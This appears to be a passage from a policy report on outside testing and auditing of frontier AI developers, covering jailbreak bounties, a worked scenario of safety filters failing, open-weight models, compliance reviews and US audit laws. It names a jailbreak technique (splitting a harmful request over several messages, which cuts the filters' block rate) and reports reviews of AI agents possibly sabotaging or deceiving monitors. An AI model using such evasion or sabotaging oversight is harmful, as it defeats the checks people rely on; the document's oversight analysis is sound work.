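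Anthropic runs a separate scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for people who attack its filters. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of its latest model and up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot publish a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also agree that the company may use their data for model development.

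OpenAI divides its bounties in a similar way. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems such as hijacked AI agents. It excluded jailbreaks, which the company pays for through private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its campaign on biological risks permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An older version of OpenAI's bounty terms extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour. Longpre and colleagues reported that the company had widened its protection after reading a draft of their proposal, but they still found it unclear which research was covered.

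Meta has not signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited it with bounties that cover catastrophic risks.

These schemes are useful because they pay skilled people to attack filters that are already in use, but they are a poor substitute for the access in Measure 3.5. Participants can test only the filtered model, and they cannot warn the public if they find that a company's filters are weak. These terms do not necessarily breach the Code, because both companies could give other evaluators better terms under separate agreements. However, if a company counted bounty participants as its independent evaluators, an open-ended ban on publication would conflict with the 30-day limit. The clause on data is easier to defend, because participants who accept it have arguably given the express permission that the Code requires.

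### A filter that fails in the fourth month

Suppose the invented developer released its model on 1 March 2026, after its filters had stopped 96% of attack prompts. In June, an evaluator with access under Measure 3.5 finds that the filters often miss a harmful request spread over several messages. She tries 200 requests both ways. The filters stop 192 (96%) when she asks directly and 150 (75%) when she splits them up, so the drop comes from the splitting rather than her choice of requests.

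She notifies the developer on Monday 15 June. If no public holidays fall in between, the developer can delay her publication until 27 July. Under the second draft's indicator, she would have had to wait until 14 August.

The developer has not broken its framework, because Rule 2 requires a 95% success rate only at release. But under the Code it may keep offering the model only if the risks are acceptable, and it judged them acceptable based on filters that now fail a quarter of the time. Until it fixes the filters, it could limit biology questions to vetted users. If that does not make the risks acceptable, it must withdraw the model.

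To help with the repair, the evaluator gives the developer 100 of her requests and keeps the other 100. The developer may use the shared requests to improve its filters, since this reduces the risk, but needs her permission to train the model itself on them. On 6 July, the new filters stop 99 of the shared requests but only 91 of those she kept, because they are partly overfitted to the shared examples. The developer revises the filters again, and on 17 July they stop 96 of 100 new requests she has written. She can publish on 27 July, and the developer has no good reason to ask for a longer delay.

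The developer should also update its Model Report, even if it repairs the filters, because its original reasoning assumed that the tests before release had covered the likely attacks, and they had not. The new assessment can reuse the results on cyberattacks, but it needs new filter tests and a new estimate of the biological risk. The developer can install the repaired filters before it finishes the update. The Code requires the update to come first only when the reason for it is a deliberate change to the model, and here the reason was the attack. If the developer approves the update on Friday 31 July, the AI Office should normally have it by 7 August.

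The discovery probably also triggers an early framework assessment, since the Code's examples of grounds for one include safeguards that have become materially less effective. The assessment should cover why the framework never required anyone to retest the filters after release. A sensible amendment to Rule 2 would require monthly tests with new attacks.

The attack may affect other models too. Suppose the developer has since released a successor without outside tests for weapons risk, because the successor resembled the March model. If the attack means the March model no longer counts as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another one or run the tests it skipped. Rival companies' filters may have the same weakness, but Measure 3.5 does not require the developer to warn them, so the evaluator would have to warn them herself.

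All this would have been harder for someone with an ordinary account. The developer's software might have suspended her account after the first few dozen requests, and the company could have said it was enforcing its usage rules, not retaliating. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from this kind of suspension.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which removes several obstacles to outside testing. Researchers don't need an account that a company could suspend, they can study the model's internal activity, and they can repeat a test years later on the same version. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the research on safeguards used Meta's Llama models for this reason. A company can still threaten legal action, because it can write restrictions into the licence.

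The Code accepts publishing the weights as one way of giving evaluators access. This may not fully satisfy Measure 3.5 if the company does not release an internal version that has fewer safeguards. The second draft also counted a free and open-source release as giving access, but a company that published the weights under a more restrictive licence had to help researchers study the model.

The company loses most of its control in exchange. It can now see how people use the model only through its own products, and for other uses it has to rely on public forums, known malware and reports from users. People who download the model can run it without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. In the June example, the 96% success rate would have applied only to the copy on the developer's own servers.

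A repair has the same limit, because nobody would have to install the safer version a developer published, and the people most likely to misuse the model would keep the old one. The Code lists recalling a model among the steps a signatory must take if necessary, but a recall cannot reach copies on other people's computers. Delaying publication of a flaw also achieves less, because the developer cannot use the time to repair those copies. A delay may still help others prepare, for example by giving software companies time to fix weaknesses the model can exploit.

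The provider must still update the Model Report after people have downloaded the weights, and the exception for unchanged models has to be applied carefully. The downloaded weights never change, but other people may connect the model to new tools, and the Code counts access to tools among the things that can change. The provider can use an update to warn the AI Office that the risk has grown, even though it can do little to reduce that risk.

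Developers therefore have to rely much more on the assessment before release. Testers should train the model to drop its refusals, give it better tools than it has today, and judge the risks on the assumption that someone will eventually do both. One of the Code's examples of a safeguard is to withhold the weights at first and widen access depending on what monitoring finds. If a company offered the model only through an interface for six months, outside evaluators would have time to find flaws while the company could still fix them. This would not reveal everything that people might do with the weights, so the company should publish them only if it could accept the risks of the model without any filters.

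## Outside review of adherence itself

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires independent outsiders to test models, but it lets signatories assess their own adherence to their frameworks. They do this yearly under Measure 1.3, and Measure 8.1 calls for outside assurance only where appropriate. A signatory could therefore comply with the Code for years without anyone outside the company checking its records against its framework.

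### What a model test leaves out

Suppose an excellent evaluator tested the invented developer's model in February 2026, a few weeks before release, and found that the filters blocked 96% of her attack prompts. Even if her result were correct, nobody could tell from it that in November the developer had run its dangerous-capability tests nine days late, or that two weeks of its storage logs were missing. She would have to read the training log to find the late tests, because they leave no trace in the model's weights.

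A bad result, such as the filters blocking only 60% of her prompts, would not show that the developer broke Rule 2 either, because that rule concerns the set of prompts its own testers used.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen:

- Auditors examine the main public product and miss a riskier internal version, or one made for a particular customer.
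- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product people use, even though the weights are the same.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for instance when software lets a model carry out a long chain of actions.
- The public interface is well defended, but the training systems or the stored weights are not.

They want auditors to examine models, the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. For example, an auditor who can account for all of a company's computing power can tell whether it has carried out a large undisclosed training run. But at the end of 2025, they found that outside assessments mostly covered what models can do, with comparatively little on how companies manage risk.

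### Who could carry out a review, and from what evidence

Homewood and colleagues worked out how an outside compliance review could fill this gap. They rated six kinds of firm on their knowledge of AI, experience of managing risk, experience of compliance reviews, reputation and ability to handle sensitive information. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) scored low on knowledge of AI and high on everything else. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research scored high on knowledge of AI but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared in May 2025.

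The other four kinds of firm have larger gaps. Consulting firms know how to manage risk and keep secrets, but they rarely offer compliance reviews. Security-assessment firms know little about AI beyond security. Small firms that specialise in auditing AI products are middling on most criteria and weak on protecting sensitive information. Law firms are good at interviewing staff and running internal investigations, and in many countries legal privilege can protect their findings from disclosure. Privilege might encourage employees to speak openly, but it would also help a company keep an unwelcome finding secret.

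For most frameworks, the best choice seems to be for firms to work together on the review. For example, an accounting firm could lead it and hire a specialist evaluator as a subcontractor. This makes the contracts more complicated and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence that a reviewer could use into four kinds:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and published reports, show how the company means to govern itself.
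- Procedural sources, such as process documents, internal reports and approval emails, show how it has turned those intentions into routines.
- Operational sources show what people do in practice. The reviewer interviews staff, sits in on meetings or follows a task from start to finish.
- Technical sources include system logs, test results, monitoring tools and the reviewer's own tests.

The later kinds of evidence reveal more but are more sensitive and take more work to collect. A reviewer is most likely to find a breach by comparing one kind with another. For example, the minutes might record that testing was on schedule, while the training log shows it was nine days late.

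### From a promise to a finding

The simplest method is to grade each promise in the framework as written, using either pass/fail or a scale such as "compliant", "partially compliant" and "noncompliant". This takes few resources, and outsiders can easily understand the results. But two reviewers may grade a vague promise differently.

A control framework is more precise. The company turns each promise into objectives, then lists the controls (specific procedures or technical measures) that achieve them. For Rule 3, the objective would be that no copy of the weights leaves a registered machine. The controls might include a weekly comparison of the storage logs with the register and an alarm that goes off when someone copies the weights. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. Financial and technology companies already use this approach. Designing the controls can be expensive,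 and rigid ones may make it harder to respond to new risks. The company may also design controls that are easier to satisfy than the promise. For example, if nobody compares the backups with the register, the company could pass every control and still break Rule 3.

Random selection can also miss gaps in the records. Suppose a developer should have 52 weekly storage logs, two of which are missing, and the reviewer picks ten weeks at random. The chance that the reviewer picks neither missing week, and so overlooks the gap, is (42 × 41) / (52 × 51), or about 65%. Counting the logs before sampling them would reveal the gap.

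The third method rates how well developed each of the company's processes is, usually on five levels. At the lowest level, for example, a company that has promised to forecast dangerous capabilities makes few or no forecasts. At the third, it makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. The company chooses a target level, often the third, and complies if it reaches that level. The ratings can help a company improve, but Homewood and colleagues think the method probably goes beyond a compliance review, which only needs to define the level that counts as compliant.

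EU audits of large online platforms offer a precedent for graded verdicts. KPMG (2026) found that 79% of the opinions in the second year of these audits were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. In the first year, the figures were 72%, 17% and 11%. The platforms may have improved or the auditors may have become more lenient, and KPMG is itself an audit firm. Even so, the middle grade is useful because it lets an auditor record a concern without calling it a violation.

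### Publication, response and timing

A company could keep its review secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report that includes the changes it plans to make. Secrecy may make staff more open and gives attackers less information, but it doesn't reassure outsiders. The nuclear industry's international association keeps the results of its reviews confidential, but a power plant can announce that it has had one. A company could truthfully make the same announcement even if it had failed its review. A summary written by the reviewer would be more informative, especially if it explained the methods and their limits. Governments and business customers could receive a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement.

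The company also needs to decide how the findings will affect its plans. Homewood and colleagues suggest that it choose in advance which actions, such as releasing a model, it would delay if the reviewer found a breach. It could delay nothing, delay until it complies in certain key areas, or delay until it complies everywhere. Deciding in advance is sensible because a company about to launch a product has a strong incentive to call a breach minor. However, the proposal would let the company act only on the findings it agrees with, so it could easily avoid a delay by disagreeing with a finding.

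A company that decides when to commission reviews can choose a moment when its records look good. If the date is fixed, staff may behave better only around that date. Reviewing before each release would make people most careful when the risk is highest, but companies would resist the delay. Homewood and colleagues propose yearly reviews even for their most thorough approach. A yearly review may come too late for rules about training, as may the company's own yearly assessment.

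### Three levels of ambition

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three approaches, though a company could mix them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and a specialist evaluator | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
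| Method | Grade the framework as written | A light set of controls | An extensive set of controls |
| Publication | A statement that the review took place | Overall result; summary for selected outsiders | Summary; fuller results for selected outsiders |
| Response to a breach | No delay | Hold back some actions until a few key areas are in order | The same, but for a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

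At the invented developer, a minimalist reviewer would read the minutes and confirm that the committee received the Model Report before it approved the release, as Rule 4 requires. For the other three rules, the reviewer would have little more than the developer's own statements and would probably find no breach.

The more ambitious review would probably uncover the late tests, because the reviewer would see dated test reports and could interview the testers who had booked by calendar date. It might take the comprehensive review, which includes system logs, to find that storage logs were missing.

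Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two approaches in their first review. The minimalist approach may be useful practice for a company that has never had a review, but it provides almost no evidence of adherence, and a public statement about it could mislead people into thinking that someone had checked the logs.

### The case for reviews, and five objections

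The main argument for outside reviews is that they would lead companies to follow their frameworks more closely. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Outsiders may also notice breaches the company has overlooked, and staff sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers. Boards and employees in other departments would learn more about what was happening in their company.

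The reviewed company's rivals would benefit too. OpenAI, for instance, has to confirm what a rival has done before it can use its marginal-risk clause to lower its own safeguards. A published review of that rival would be much better evidence than rumour, and might show that OpenAI had no reason to lower them.

These benefits depend on the review being genuine. Outside auditors checked Gujarat's factories for years, and many of them reported false readings. Homewood and colleagues discuss five difficulties and suggest ways to deal with each.

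The most obvious risk of outside review is that reviewers could leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, but the count apparently covers outside parties of every kind, so it is a poor measure of the risk from reviewers. A company can record which files each reviewer opens, limit access to what each person's task requires and keep sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions should be enough for most adherence reviews, which rarely require access to the model weights. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that companies be selective about what they share, but this is a weaker solution because a company could withhold a file showing that it breached its framework.

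The cost of outside review is a serious problem mainly for small companies, since some of the work is the same whatever the company's size. A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by reviewing itself first, which signatories of the Code have to do anyway. The internal review also lets the company tidy up before the reviewers arrive. That is welcome if it fixes a faulty procedure, but reviewers should still ask for a list of everything the internal review found and fixed.

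Reviewers can also wrongly pass a company that broke its rules, perhaps because they hope to be hired again, or wrongly fail one that followed them. Homewood and colleagues recommend giving reviewers enough information, using more than one reviewer, and avoiding firms that sell the company other services. These steps would prevent many honest mistakes, but the company would still choose its reviewers. To guard against unfair findings, Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors through a structured process, but not influence the conclusions.

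Vague promises are harder to deal with. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace optional wording with conditions. For example, a company that says it "may" consult outside experts could specify when it must. They also suggest requiring reviewers to list the promises that need clearer definitions. The second suggestion is better because a company that benefits from vague wording has little reason to improve it until someone points it out.

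Finally, employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear their managers, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or want to protect the value of their shares. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help, though anonymity offers little protection if only three people ran the tests. Homewood and colleagues also mention paying bonuses for compliance, but this could give staff another reason to hide a breach. It would be safer to reward people for reporting one. Reviewers should rely on logs wherever they can, since logs depend less on what employees are willing to disclose.

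### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits, which would verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would therefore cover adequacy and legal compliance as well as adherence. To show how far readers can rely on a particular audit, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

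| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal data; samples of logs; decision and computing records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in records they did not sample; hidden training runs |
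| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are rough guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

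For adherence, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. AAL-2 auditors compare policy with practice, and in one example conclusion they confirm that the company followed its release procedure. They would probably find the invented developer's late tests, which were an honest mistake. If a manager had altered the training log to hide them, an AAL-2 audit could easily miss them, because the first two levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors.

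Labelling audits in this way should help prevent a misunderstanding common in finance, where the public often believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, so that the finding lapses when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, which would discourage refusal much more than simply noting that evidence was unavailable.

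### What outsiders have reviewed so far

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to outside compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. In its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic promises to have a third party review roughly once a year whether the company kept the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review does not cover "substantive outcomes". For example, the reviewer could check whether Anthropic published a report on its models' risks every three to six months and shared the full version with at least 200 employees, but would not judge the report's reasoning.

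Neither company appears to have published such a review by early December 2026. In its policy, Anthropic promises to commission reviews but makes no promise to publish them, so the lack of a published review is not evidence of a breach. But without publication, outsiders cannot tell whether a review has taken place.

METR's assessments of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest published examples of outside review of adherence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, and agreed. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of them work at METR.

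METR then reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and published both reviews (METR, 2026). It again had access to the unredacted text. In its review of the later version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in some places.

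METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was less favourable. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. This does not mean that the risk was high, but it shows that an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still publish an unwelcome conclusion.

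METR judged the quality of the arguments Anthropic made in all three risk reports. A reviewer of adherence would instead have checked whether staff tested the models on time and whether the right people approved their release.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic (2026) had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was not such a model, so it went further than its current policy requires. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post about the August report, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for that report.

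METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. The assessment covered a single month. METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought and examined non-public evidence. According to METR, the companies could decide which of that evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also stated that the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Every redacted review should include a statement like this, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the missing parts matter.

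Reviews at OpenAI have been harder to interpret. Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI and found serious gaps in its monitoring of its AI agents, but that OpenAI had redacted large parts of their 61-page report. In December, an Apollo researcher complained that OpenAI had reduced a planned assessment, which six evaluators were to carry out over four months, to one part of one model's training. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

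Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, reported that both companies had tried to control what outside evaluators published. OpenAI said it made cuts to protect confidential information. Some cuts are reasonable, but reviewers need contracts that guarantee their right to report at least which rule a company broke and when, since those details would rarely reveal a trade secret.

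### Scoring companies from public documents

Outsiders can also score companies on what they publish, without asking for permission or signing a confidentiality agreement. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, last published in July 2026. The institute gathers evidence about each company for a panel of independent reviewers to assess.

Public documents let outside reviewers compare frameworks and notice when a company weakens its promises. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This is mainly evidence about whether the frameworks are adequate, since a company can fully follow a weakened framework.

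They can also reveal a breach if the developer promised to publish something. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a document was published, although the company and its critics may still disagree about what it promised.

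Most promises concern things that happen in private. A scorer can count Anthropic's risk reports but not the employees who received the full version. The invented developer would probably score well, because its rules are short, precise and easy to check. A scorer might praise Rule 1 in the year the developer broke it. A careful company that published little would probably get a lower score. Such scoring is therefore most useful for choosing questions for a reviewer with access to the records to ask.

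### A reviewer's verdict on Rule 2

Suppose an outside reviewer examines the invented developer's filter tests. The filters blocked 384 of 400 attack prompts, four more than Rule 2 requires. The reviewer confirms that the testers chose the prompts in advance and reported every result, so the developer has met Rule 2 as written.

The reviewer may still doubt that the filters block 95% of attacks in general, because another 400 prompts would have given a slightly different result. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated as follows:

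1. The observed rate is 384 / 400 = 0.96.
2. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary between random samples of this size, is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 400) ≈ 0.0098.
3. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, and 1.96 × 0.0098 ≈ 0.019.
4. It therefore runs from about 94.1% to 97.9%.

If the testers repeated the exercise many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The simple formula is slightly inaccurate for rates close to 100%. A better formula, the Wilson interval, gives the 93.6% to 97.5% range quoted earlier for the same test. Both ranges include rates below 95%.

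If the filters' true block rate were 95%, they would stop 384 or more out of 400 attacks about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is above 95%. At the same observed rate of 96%, the developer would need roughly 1,500 prompts to raise the lower end of the simple interval to 95%.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which attack prompts rarely are. Suppose the testers used 40 methods of attack and wrote ten versions of each. If one version gets through, the other nine are more likely to as well. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same method, the 400 prompts provide only as much information as about 210 independent ones (400 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)), and the interval widens to between 93.4% and 98.6%. No interval allows for a method the testers never tried, such as splitting a request over several messages, which cut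 the success rate to 75% in June.

The reviewer should therefore record that the developer met Rule 2 and comment that the evidence is weak, much as a platform auditor can give a positive opinion with comments. If Rule 2 had required the filters to block at least 95% of all attacks, the reviewer should have found that the developer had not shown that it complied. The test would not show a breach either, since the true rate could easily be 96% or 97%. To make the rule more meaningful, the developer could specify how many prompts the testers must use, who writes them and how many different methods they must cover, and require the lower end of the interval to reach 95%.

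## Audit duties and pledges in the United States

Illinois will be the first US state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor to check whether they follow their frameworks. The EU's Code leaves this check to the developers themselves. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law goes significantly further than the earlier laws in California and New York. No federal law covers the subject, but there is a bill in Congress, and six companies have made a voluntary pledge to the White House.

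### What an Illinois auditor checks

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The audit duty applies only to large developers of such models, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards,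 the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.

The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains these duties, which includes whether the developer:

- published a framework on all ten subjects and followed it;
- published a justification for any material change to the framework within 30 days;
- published a report on each new model by the time it released the model;
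- sent the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework.

Because the Act makes following the framework a legal duty, a finding on whether a company followed its framework is also a finding on whether it obeyed the law. The auditor need not judge whether the framework is strict enough, and the Act sets no minimum, so a developer with very weak rules could still pass. However, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them, which could reveal procedures too weak to catch a breach.

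The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", with the reasons for them and recommendations. The Act defines neither phrase. Suppose the invented developer ran its dangerous-capability tests nine days late in 2028. One auditor might consider the delay immaterial and leave it out, while another might report it because the developer had trained the model well past a trigger point without testing it. Under the Code, the developer itself would have to record the lapse, however minor. An outside audit in Illinois could therefore reveal less than an honest self-assessment in the EU, though readers have more reason to believe the audit.

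The first reports may also take a while to appear, because the Act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If a developer hired its first auditor on 1 December 2028 and the audit took six months, it would receive the report on 1 June 2029 and have until 1 July to publish it, nearly three years after the governor signed the law.

### Independence, access and publication

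The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. An accounting firm can therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, which is close to the partnership that Homewood and colleagues favoured. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none yet exist specifically for AI developers.

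To protect auditors' independence, the Illinois Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the fee depend on the result. The Act expressly allows ordinary fees, which settles a question the Code leaves open. But it does not define "financial interest", which usually means something like shares or a loan. An auditor could probably still qualify if it earned ten times as much from advising the developer as from auditing it, or if its main donor owned a large stake in the developer.

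The report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had, and the lead auditor must sign it. A former employee who still held shares could take part, but readers should be able to find out about the shares. The developer chooses the auditor, and the Act does not limit how many years an auditor can keep a client. Even the old rules in Gujarat, under which auditors filed so many false pollution readings, had a three-year limit.

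Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can require them to read the materials at its offices and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These restrictions protect secrets but could make some checks very difficult, such as comparing 52 weekly storage logs with a register of machines, which an auditor cannot do from memory. The Act refers to materials but doesn't mention staff or computer systems, so an auditor who wanted to interview the testers might depend on the developer's cooperation.

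Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency-management agency and its Attorney General also get a redacted copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain some. Still, the developer makes the redactions, and a breach could go unnoticed if it classified the details as a trade secret.

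Even so, the public will learn more about adherence from the Illinois law than from the Code, which does not require companies to publish their self-assessments. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification.

### California, New York and Virginia

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act. Its main addition is the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither older law has an equivalent, although both require developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess risks.

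Without audits, California has to learn of breaches from outsiders who compare a company's published documents with its framework (as The Midas Project did with OpenAI's), from employees who report what they have seen, or from state investigations. None of these involves regular checks of the records of a company that nobody suspects. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step, meant to produce evidence for later policies, and write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

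Two California measures from 2026 deal with auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified on the bills. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups of interested parties to set standards for "independent verification organisations", which would check whether developers follow safety protocols and the law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. By the coalition's account, neither measure requires developers to commission an audit.

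Illinois requires audits but has few rules about auditors, while California is writing rules for auditors without yet requiring audits. The two approaches could complement each other. If California finished its standards before 2028, Illinois auditors could use them, since the field still lacks accepted standards. Auditors who worked at a developer's offices in California might also have to join that state's register. The register's value depends largely on its entry requirements, because a list open to anyone would identify auditors without showing whether they are competent. The working groups also need scrutiny because developers would benefit from undemanding standards.

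New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies on disclosure. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead a bill that would require two kinds of outside check. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps adherence and adequacy apart and gives them to different assessors:

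| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| What the assessor judges | Whether the developer follows its framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
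| Who can do it | A competent third party | An organisation that the US Department of Commerce has licensed |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The bill's audit provisions repeat much of the Illinois law, including its rules on fees and financial interests, but give auditors wider access, covering staff and computer systems as well as documents. The bill would also cover companies that spend heavily while their revenue is still low. For example, a start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need an audit under the bill but not under the Illinois law.

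The verification provisions are more ambitious. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how vague they could be. Licensed verifiers would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get the text softened before the department saw it.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is permissive for rare disasters. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass, though many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a catastrophe. Verifiers would also have to estimate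 economic benefits, which is a strange task for people who specialise in attacking models or reading logs. Developers would have a reason to promise large benefits.

The licensing rules are better designed. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. The department would have to revoke a licence if new technology made a verifier's methods obsolete, which addresses the worry that accreditation keeps outdated tests in use. It would also revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make.

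That last rule gives verifiers something to lose by being lenient. The effect may be modest, because the developer would still choose its verifier and a weak safeguard can go unnoticed for years. Verifiers might also protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to pick out. The sponsors seem aware that verifiers could become less independent. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress's auditor would report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry.

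Some accountants have criticized the bill. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The point about records also applies to the Illinois law, which requires a developer to keep the audit report but not the training and storage logs an auditor would need to write one. If the invented developer's logs for two weeks in January are missing, even an excellent auditor cannot determine where the weights were during that time.

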